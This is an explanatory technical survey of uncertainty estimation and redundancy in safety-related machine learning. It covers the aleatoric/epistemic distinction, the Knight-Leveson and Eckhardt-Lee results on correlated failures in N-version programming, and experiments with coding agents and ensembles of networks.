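Suppose half of all grey blurs at a certain distance are people and half are posts. The detector reports a post, but the blur is a person. The uncertainty is aleatoric, yet the failure is systematic under IEC 61508, because no part has worn out and removing the error takes a design change, such as a sharper camera.

Random hardware failures do not fit one kind of uncertainty either. Even when the failure rate of a relay is known, the moment it fails is a matter of chance. But engineers estimate that rate from a limited number of failures, so the rate is epistemically uncertain. Li makes the same point about wind loads on buildings in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind is random, but engineers model it from historical data, and their model improves as they collect more.

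The boundary between the two kinds also moves when engineers change the system. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (another form of "aleatoric") if not. If the carmaker adds a thermal camera, a warm blur is probably a person and a cold one is probably a post, so the camera can reduce uncertainty that no number of ordinary photographs could. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that such a change usually increases epistemic uncertainty, because the network needs more examples to learn from more complicated inputs.

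Several other sources agree that what counts as "irreducible" depends on what people are allowed to change. Bensalem and colleagues say that training cannot reduce the Bayes error, but that developers can reduce it when they collect and prepare the data. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise describes measuring additional features as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to the coin toss, which becomes predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. Haußmann and colleagues give radioactive decay as a limit, because under standard quantum mechanics no richer model could predict when an atom will decay.

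This dependence on the model makes it awkward to classify failures by the kind of uncertainty behind them. A review of earthquake-hazard analysis from the National Academies Press questions whether analysts need to separate the two kinds at all, since the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models they select. The safety standards' division is more stable, because the missed pedestrian is a systematic failure whether or not anyone has thought of a thermal camera.

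### Confident errors

The scheme's most serious gap is in handling errors that show almost no uncertainty of either kind. If all four members of the ensemble give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01, both uncertainty estimates are close to zero and give no warning if a pedestrian is there.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, labelled wrongly. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83 per cent and the other "stone wall" with 88 per cent. They also reproduce a scathing film review that a program correctly classified as negative. The program classified it as positive after researchers changed one "this" to "that".

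A defender of the scheme can reply that the uncertainty was there but the method failed to detect it. On that view, developers who had never tested the detector on wheelchair users were epistemically uncertain about them, regardless of the ensemble's figures. This is reasonable, but then "epistemic uncertainty" describes what the developers know, and engineers can't determine that from the network's output.

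### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that researchers do not agree on what the two terms mean. Their main example is a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one that assigns "yes" a probability of 1 and one that assigns "no" a probability of 1, much like the evenly split ensemble. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain plausible. Other researchers define it by how far an input lies from the training data, which the example does not specify.

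Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error remains however much data they collect, so researchers who take the type of model as given count it as aleatoric. Others count it as epistemic, because a curved model would remove it. In Bensalem and colleagues' terms, the dispute is about whether the approximation error is aleatoric or epistemic.

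The estimates are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods, so both put the images in much the same order. The aleatoric estimate was about as good at detecting unfamiliar images as the epistemic estimate, which is meant to detect them. Better estimation methods might reduce the overlap, but they would not resolve the conflicting definitions.

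Kirchhof and colleagues aim their criticism mainly at chatbots and other language-model agents. If a user asks an ambiguous question, the uncertainty looks irreducible until the agent asks what the user meant. They accept that separate figures for reducible and irreducible uncertainty have been useful in more structured tasks such as classification. Most of the safety functions that engineers now consider for neural networks are classification tasks.

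*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to researchers using two terms for several quantities, including how unsure a model is, how much more data would help, how accurate the model is and how noisy the data are. The paper proposes starting from a decision instead and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action.

For example, suppose that braking unnecessarily carries a loss of 1 unit, hitting a pedestrian carries a loss of 1,000, and braking for a real pedestrian carries none. If the probability of a pedestrian is 50 per cent, the car should brake, and its expected loss is 0.5. If the probability is 2 per cent, the car should still brake, but its expected loss is 0.98 because it will nearly always brake unnecessarily. The 2 per cent case is therefore almost twice as uncertain when measured by expected loss, although it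 is much less uncertain when measured by entropy, at 0.14 bits compared with 1 bit. Expected loss also measures the value of better information. In the 2 per cent case, a sensor that settled whether anyone was there would reduce the loss by 0.98 units on average.

### When the estimates point to the wrong remedy

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual methods cannot detect a bias that all members of an ensemble share. Suppose that four networks estimate the distance to pedestrians, and in fog all of them are 4 metres short. The sensor's own noise has a variance of only 0.25. Each network also learns to predict how noisy its answers are, from the gaps between its estimates and the correct distances. It therefore learns a variance of:

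bias² + noise variance = 16 + 0.25 = 16.25

The members' predictions agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero and the whole 16.25 appears to be noise. Developers who trusted these figures might buy a better sensor when they needed to improve the network.

Jiménez and colleagues showed this effect on artificial data. In one region, the correct answer changed rapidly with the input but contained almost no noise. The ensemble failed to learn these changes, and its estimates for the region were substantial noise and low epistemic uncertainty. They also point out that each method captures only part of the variation between possible networks. For instance, if the members of an ensemble share one training set, their disagreement reflects their different random starting points but not the effect of drawing a different sample of data.

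Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose all training examples come from one place, where the correct answers are coin tosses. At a second place, the correct answer depends entirely on a hidden switch, which is equally likely to be on or off. The uncertainty about the second place is 1 bit, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew the switch's position would have none. A million more examples from the first place would not reduce that uncertainty, because they contain no information about the switch, but one example from the second place would eliminate it.

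Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only different data can reduce. A carmaker that has filmed only in summer could collect another million summer images and still not know how well its detector works in snow. Even if 1 in 10,000 images showed snow, the carmaker would need roughly 10,000 images before it learned much about snow.

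Young also tested whether an ensemble's disagreement reveals such a gap, using a version of the problem in which the answer matched the switch 90 per cent of the time. The correct epistemic figure was 0.53 bits, as for the ensemble with two members at 0.9 and two at 0.1. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the problem. Their disagreement was about 0.33 bits early on, but fell to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. By then, each network had learned that 50/50 was the best answer for anyone who did not know the switch's position. Because the members agreed almost perfectly, the formula classed nearly all of the uncertainty as aleatoric.

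That result applies to networks that learn from many versions of a problem. Young analysed an ensemble trained once on a single dataset, using a simple linear model with more parameters than examples. In this model, the disagreement depends on the spread of the random starting values. Doubling the spread quadruples the variance between members, even though the data and the problem stay the same. Practical networks fall between these two cases, so the size of the error in a real detector is unclear. The proofs are still a strong reason not to treat disagreement as a direct measurement of what the developers do not know.

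### A third kind for the unforeseen

Some researchers add ontological uncertainty, which covers things missing from the model entirely. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) illustrates it with a universe of two planets. An observer who knows only how often a planet visits each region is aleatorically uncertain about where it is now. If the observer treats lumpy planets as points, the resulting inaccuracy is epistemic. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that a third planet, which nobody had considered, makes the two planets move in ways that contradict every prediction.

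A classifier with a fixed list of categories is a simple example of this problem. If its only categories are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road", their probabilities always add up to 1, even when a horse runs onto the road. No category covers the horse, and every member of an ensemble may output "empty road".

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses "ontological uncertainty" for gaps left in a specification because a system operates in an open environment, where engineers cannot list every condition in advance. This overlaps with what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) defines ontological uncertainty more broadly, as doubt about whether the chosen variables, categories and type of model are adequate. It notes that policy analysts call much the same thing "deep" uncertainty and economists call it "Knightian" uncertainty.

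Ontological uncertainty is a useful reminder to look for missing assumptions, but the category is difficult to apply. Gansch and Adee admit that the line between it and epistemic uncertainty is blurred, and suggest using the observer's surprise as a rough guide. By that test, the uncertainty about the horse is ontological for a team that never thought of horses, and epistemic for a team that listed horses but had no pictures of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that anyone can reduce uncertainty about a prediction much if something completely unpredictable may happen.

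Gansch and Adee conclude that redundancy and uncertainty estimates inside the car help little against the unforeseen, because engineers can build in protection only against what they know about. They recommend watching for surprises after release and updating the system. Restricting where the car drives also reduces the number of surprises it can encounter.

### Choosing between data, sensors and a fallback

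Safety researchers took up the distinction for practical reasons. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) argued that ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, leaves out epistemic uncertainty, and that developers of safety-related systems need to reduce this too. Haußmann and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty by source, which makes it easier to match each source with a remedy:

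| Source of error | Kind of uncertainty | What engineers can try |
|---|---|---|
| The image is ambiguous | Aleatoric | A better or additional sensor, or a fallback |
| The type of model cannot represent the task | Epistemic | A different architecture |
| There are too few examples | Epistemic | More data of the same kind |
| The result depends on random choices in training | Epistemic | A more stable training procedure, or an average of several networks |
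| Conditions in use differ from those in training | Epistemic | Data from the new conditions, or limits on use |

Engineers get more reliable guidance from experiments than from an ensemble's figures. They can train the network on half the data, then on all of it. If the error rate falls clearly, more data of the same kind will probably help. If it hardly changes, they can ask people to label the images the network gets wrong. If people also fail, the camera is probably limiting accuracy, but if they succeed easily, the network or the range of its training data needs work.

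A system needs less information to decide when to use a fallback. Weiss and Tonella propose a supervisor, a program that rejects any answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and starts a safe procedure, such as stopping a car at the side of the road. The total uncertainty is enough for this, because the car should stop whether the image is ambiguous or unfamiliar. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly argue that the source of uncertainty may not matter if a system has to answer at once, but becomes important when the system can wait, refuse to answer or collect more information. A supervisor that relies on these estimates cannot catch errors that the network makes with high confidence, so engineers also need a check that does not depend on the network's confidence.

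The distinction has one more use, which bears directly on redundancy. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on each other. Suppose that an engineer installs two relays from one batch without knowing whether the batch is good or bad, and considers both equally likely. A relay from a good batch fails on demand with probability 0.001, and one from a bad batch with probability 0.009, so the average is 0.005. Within either batch, the relays fail independently. But if one relay fails, the batch is probably bad, and the other relay is then more likely to fail as well. The probability that both fail is:

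½ × 0.001² + ½ × 0.009² = 0.000041

An engineer who simply squared the average would get 0.000025, which is about 40 per cent too low.

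## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for nearly everyone who attempts the task. If one program gets an input wrong, that input is probably hard, so a second program is more likely to get it wrong too. Failures of two relays from a batch of unknown quality are related in the same way, because one failure suggests that the batch is bad. Experiments with students in the 1980s and with AI coding agents in 2026 both found many more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. A vote among several programs is still usually more reliable than one program chosen at random.

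### N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The N programs, called versions, run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. Unlike copies of one program, separately written versions might have different bugs. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes two ways to get different versions. Under random diversity, the teams simply work separately. Under enforced diversity, the project seeks different algorithms or data structures.

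Supporters hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently because their defects would be unrelated. They also expected to save money, because each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, cite a suggestion that customers could buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

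Engineers were already using the method with two versions. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red. Two versions are enough when the system has a safe state, because it then fails dangerously only if both versions are wrong and their outputs are too close for the error to be detected.

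### 27 programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then determines whether to launch an interceptor.

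Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

The students' programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the versions' failure rates and failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is:

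P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

A similar formula gives P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails. Two or more then fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, which comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

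In a first analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same mistakes from the same teachers. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Because of this, one program failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too.

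Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and small angles have nearly equal cosines. The cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees, for example, differ by less than 0.00001. This fault made two versions fail together on only eight inputs, so a shared fault may cause few shared failures.

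### Objections to the experiment

Avižienis and several former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that the 200 acceptance tests were too few for critical software. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because a voter compares outputs and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this happen in their own programs, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code. Their programs also had lower failure rates than any the critics had published.

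The best answer to the critics came from a NASA-led group that studied 20 programs developed with a method close to the one the critics preferred (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, this group also found that the versions did not fail independently.

The experiment's small scale is a more serious limitation. The students' programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson accept that the result might not hold for other programs. N-version programming still seems to have reduced failures in their experiment, and they never concluded that it is useless. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three with a majority vote failed on about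 40. If the versions had failed independently, the average for groups of three would have been about 1.

### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had explained the pattern before Knight and Leveson published their results. The argument of Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, needs only a few steps:

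1. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write for one specification. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on x.
2. Choose two versions at random, independently of each other. Both fail on x with probability θ(x)².
3. Average over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs in use. One version fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²].
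4. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions fail under independence. The variance is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly that often only if θ is the same for every input that occurs in use, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

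Suppose θ is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. Then:

E[θ] = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109

(E[θ])² ≈ 0.00012

E[θ²] = 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0010

The two versions fail together more than eight times as often as they would if their failures were independent overall. If the first version is known to have failed, the chance that the second has failed too rises from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent, because the input is almost certainly a hard one. This happens even though no team has copied another and the two randomly chosen versions still fail independently on any given input.

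A majority vote among three versions fails on a given input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, by the same formula as for the three smoke detectors. The average over the inputs is 0.0028, about a quarter of a single version's failure probability. If the versions failed independently, it would be 0.00035.

The formula averages over all the versions that teams might write. A particular pair may do better than this average, and a perfect pair would never fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a coin landing heads twice in a row, which does not show that the coin is biased.

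They also calculated how many versions are needed to bring the failure probability below one in a billion. In one invented example, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and about 99 per cent of inputs cause no version to fail. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed because some inputs are more difficult than others.

Adding versions can make a system less reliable if most programmers make the same mistake on enough of the inputs. When more than half of the possible versions get an input wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single version, and each further pair of versions makes a wrong result more likely still. The same happens with repeated samples from a language model. If at least half of the possible versions get each input right, voting does at least as well on average as a single version.

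### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that versions made by methods A and B fail on input x:

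P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose that each method finds a tenth of the inputs hard, with the same failure probabilities as before. The result depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail |
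|---|---|
| All | 0.0010 |
| One tenth | 0.00012 |
| None | 0.00002 |

With an overlap of one tenth, the covariance is zero, so the two versions fail together as often as independent versions would. With no overlap, they fail together about one-sixth as often.

The model shows what different methods could achieve, but a project can't assume that its own methods differ in the right way. Two teams using different programming languages may still face the same difficult geometry. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) therefore distinguishes between differences in how people work, differences in the programs they produce, and differences in when those programs fail. Only the third kind protects the system, and the first two just make the third more likely.

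Testing can reduce the differences between separately written programs. If two teams debug their versions with the same tests, both versions become more reliable, but the faults that remain are the ones those tests cannot find, so the remaining failures may overlap more. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Sharing tests is usually still worthwhile, because removing a fault from one version cannot add a shared failure if the correction is sound.

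### The same experiment with AI agents

Paying for several development teams was always a major obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment this way, using the original specification. They combined five coding agents, which let a language model write and run code, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests.

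On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different languages did not reliably prevent versions from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

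Most of the faulty versions contained the same mistake in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the condition allows a radius of 6, a faulty version wrongly calculates that the points do not fit.

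For two other conditions, the specification did not make clear which of two ways to measure an angle the programs should use. The two measurements are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when a program compares numbers with limited precision. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle errors better than the circle errors, where the task was clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. Knight and Leveson also blamed gaps in mathematical understanding for their students' shared faults, and found no ambiguity that had caused them.

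Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups (68 per cent) never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single versions.

Much of the drop in the average comes from one very bad version, which failed on 10,469 inputs, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures each. Voting corrects such a version's errors unless another version in the group has the same ones. Littlewood and colleagues had already described diversity as insurance against getting an unusually unreliable program.

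The Eckhardt–Lee model accounts for most of the remaining failures. The published totals are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, θ, the share of versions that fail, would be 18/48, or 0.375. A group of three gets them wrong if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 groups, or 31 per cent. The average group would then fail on 131 inputs, which matches the measured figure.

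None of the 11 admitted versions from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any one of them alone did as well as the best group. The experiment covered one task, with one attempt for each combination of agent, model and language. The models share much of their training data, which could lead them to make the same mistakes.

### Redundancy effectiveness

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, so their results depend less on any one task. They had 12 language models write programs in five languages with three kinds of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a group of programs taking a majority vote, passed every remaining test for a problem.

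They also introduced redundancy effectiveness, which compares the actual benefit of voting with the benefit that independent failures would have brought:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one version) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of one version)

For example, a single version might have a reliability of 0.88, and voting might raise that to 0.91. If voting would have raised it to 0.95 had the versions failed independently, the effectiveness is 0.03 / 0.07, or about 0.43.

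In the experiment, reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five, so voting delivered less than half of the benefit that independence promised. With three versions, it depended mainly on whether they came from different models:

| What the versions have in common | Effectiveness if it is the same for all three | Effectiveness if it differs for at least two |
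|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

One prompt asked for unconventional solutions, but this made little difference. The choice of models mattered more. Groups of three versions drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.59, and groups of five reached 0.69.

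High effectiveness doesn't necessarily mean high reliability, because weak versions have more room to improve. The most reliable pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 with voting, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues therefore recommend testing the best single model before paying for several. This is sensible when developers can tell in advance which model is best, but using several is more valuable when they can't, because it protects against choosing a weak one.

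Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, which required working out how values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same fault, which was to rely on overall figures such as the grid's size and ignore the layout. Programs can therefore share a misunderstanding even when they fail on different tests. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed, which are often the ones that worry safety engineers most.

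The independence baseline assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any of a problem's tests. By the Eckhardt–Lee argument, differences in difficulty between tests would be enough to make voting do worse than this baseline, so a low score doesn't prove that the models have the same habits. The study also left out the largest models available, and its figures may differ for stronger models.

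### How far engineers can rely on the gain

Older experiments found larger gains than the factor of three in the AI agents' experiment. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) summarise Knight and Leveson's data and a study of a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. They conclude that diverse software lowers the probability of failure on demand by a factor of about 10 to 100 on average. A factor of 10 could move a safety function up one safety integrity level if the hardware and the development process also met the requirements. However, a particular pair of programs may gain less than the average.

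The gain from adding a second version is hardest to demonstrate when the target failure rate is very low. Suppose tests show that each of two versions fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. If the versions fail independently, both will fail together on at most 1 demand in 100 million. To confirm this rate directly with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 300 million demands without a shared failure, which is the testing they had hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

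Aircraft makers have made different choices about diverse software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used it on the A320, A330 and A340, but the certification of these aircraft did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which every version would have shared.

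## How independently do separately trained networks fail?

Separately trained networks fail on the same inputs much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Changing the random seed or training set removes some of the shared errors, and changing the architecture or training objective usually removes more. Ten copies of one model can be little better than a single copy. Language models from competing companies also share many errors. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap in errors comes from similar training and how much from questions that are hard for any model.

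### Five ways to make networks differ

In 2019 Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba applied N-version programming to machine learning, using several trained models in place of several programs. Developers can change at least five things to make such models differ: the random seed, the training data, the architecture, the input (by adding a second camera, for example) or the objective, which is the quantity that training optimizes.

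The easiest way to make separately trained networks differ is to change the random seed. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models of equal quality can give the same patient different predictions only because their seeds differ. In other cases the models agreed on a wrong answer, and training another model with a new seed would probably not have helped.

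Larger changes in training tend to make errors less correlated. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found the least correlated errors between models trained with different objectives and on different large datasets. For example, one network might learn to sort photographs into categories and another to match photographs with captions. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also found more variety between training runs that differed in their settings, data, starting values or objective.

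Training networks separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined whether carmakers could rely on redundant networks to prove that a car drives more safely than a person. In at least some cases, the networks' errors stayed correlated even when their training data, architecture and training were all separate. Loss functions meant to make the errors independent did not remove the correlation either.

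### Pairs of digit readers

An early experiment shows how much the errors of separately trained networks can overlap. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, paired networks that read handwritten digits and accepted an answer only when both networks gave it. The networks were either fully connected, with each neuron receiving every output of the previous layer, or convolutional, with small filters scanning the image. Networks of the same type differed in how many bits they used to represent each number.

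These figures for 10,000 test images follow from the percentages that Doran and Reif published:

| Pair | Errors of each network | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, measured | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 160 and 151 | 2.4 | 126 | 112 |
| One of each type | 160 and 42 | 0.7 | 25 | 19 |
| Two convolutional networks | 42 and 49 | 0.2 | 24 | 21 |

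All three pairs failed together far more often than independent networks would have. Replacing one of the two fully connected networks with a convolutional one cut the shared wrong answers from 112 to 19. Much of that improvement came from using a better network rather than from mixing architectures, since two convolutional networks shared only 21.

The agreement rule still reduced the number of wrong answers, from 42 for the better network in the mixed pair by itself to 19 for the pair. In exchange, the pair gave no answer for 158 images. That may be a good trade for a machine that can safely stop, but it is a worse one for a car on a motorway.

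Doran and Reif also split the 60,000 training images in half, trained one convolutional network on each half and added their outputs. Together, the two networks got 99.57 per cent of the test images right, slightly less than the 99.58 per cent for one network trained on all the images.

### Weighted votes on traffic signs

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three architectures trained on the same photographs of traffic signs. They counted an error as severe if it could lead to a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. They tested the networks and several ways of combining them on about 6,300 images:

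| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Sum of probabilities | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted sum of probabilities | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote did no better than EfficientNetB0 alone, because two weaker networks can outvote the best one. The rule for ties made this worse, because when all three networks disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate of them.

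Soft voting adds up the networks' probabilities, so a more confident network has more influence. In the weighted version, Gao and colleagues also gave riskier networks less weight, with a severe error adding ten times as much risk as a minor one. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

Suppose EfficientNetB0 gives "30" a probability of 0.8 and "80" a probability of 0.2, while the other two networks each give "30" 0.3 and "80" 0.7. The majority vote is for "80", and the unweighted sum of the probabilities is also higher for "80", at 1.6 to 1.4. But the weighted sum is higher for "30", at 0.59 to 0.41.

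Weighting produced the best safety results, but the drop from 17 severe errors to 11 is a difference of only six images. Since all three networks learned from the same photographs, they would probably all have trouble with a kind of sign missing from those photographs.

### Why boxes are harder to vote on than labels

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label. Before detectors can vote, the system has to work out which of their boxes refer to the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, do this with a common measure of overlap:

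intersection over union = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

They match two boxes if the labels agree and this ratio is at least 0.5. Suppose two detectors each draw a 10 × 10 box around the same pedestrian. If one box is shifted 2 units sideways from the other, the ratio is 80/120, or 0.67, and the boxes count as one pedestrian. If it is shifted 4 units, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, and the system counts two pedestrians, each found by only one detector.

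The system then needs a rule for which boxes to keep. The affirmative rule keeps every box, the consensus rule keeps only those that at least half of the detectors support, and the unanimous rule keeps only those that all of them support. With the 4-unit shift, the unanimous rule would delete both boxes, even though both detectors found the pedestrian. The affirmative rule would keep both, but it also keeps every false detection.

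Nagao and Machida therefore propose two measures that don't depend on the voting rule. They adapted both from measures that Machida had introduced for classifiers in 2019:

coverage = 1 − average share of objects that all detectors get wrong

certainty = 1 − average share of objects that at least one detector gets wrong

The "objects" here include false detections as well as real things. Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The 2019 measures would both be 0, because they count a whole image as wrong if it contains any error.

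Coverage is the highest reliability that any voting rule could achieve with these detectors, and certainty is the lowest. A real system usually falls short of coverage because it can't identify which detector is right.

Nagao and Machida tested the measures on images from a driving simulator:

| Versions | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| One model, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 |
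| Five models, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 |

The share of objects that every version got wrong fell from 19.4 per cent to 9.7 per cent with five cameras, and to 4.4 per cent with five models. These gains are smaller than independence would give. Two different models shared errors on 9.6 per cent of objects, while two independent detectors as good as the first would share errors on about 3.8 per cent (0.194²).

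Similar models added little coverage. Three detectors from the YOLO family together had a coverage of 0.869, while two detectors with different architectures, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.929.

Higher coverage did not always improve the final output. The single detector had a mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1, of 0.522. With five cameras, the score fell to 0.387 or lower under all three voting rules. The extra cameras were 30 to 60 centimetres from the central one, so objects appeared in slightly different places, and the scoring used only the central view. A system that first corrected for the cameras' positions might do better. The experiment also did not include a broken camera, although protection against camera failure is an obvious reason to install a second one.

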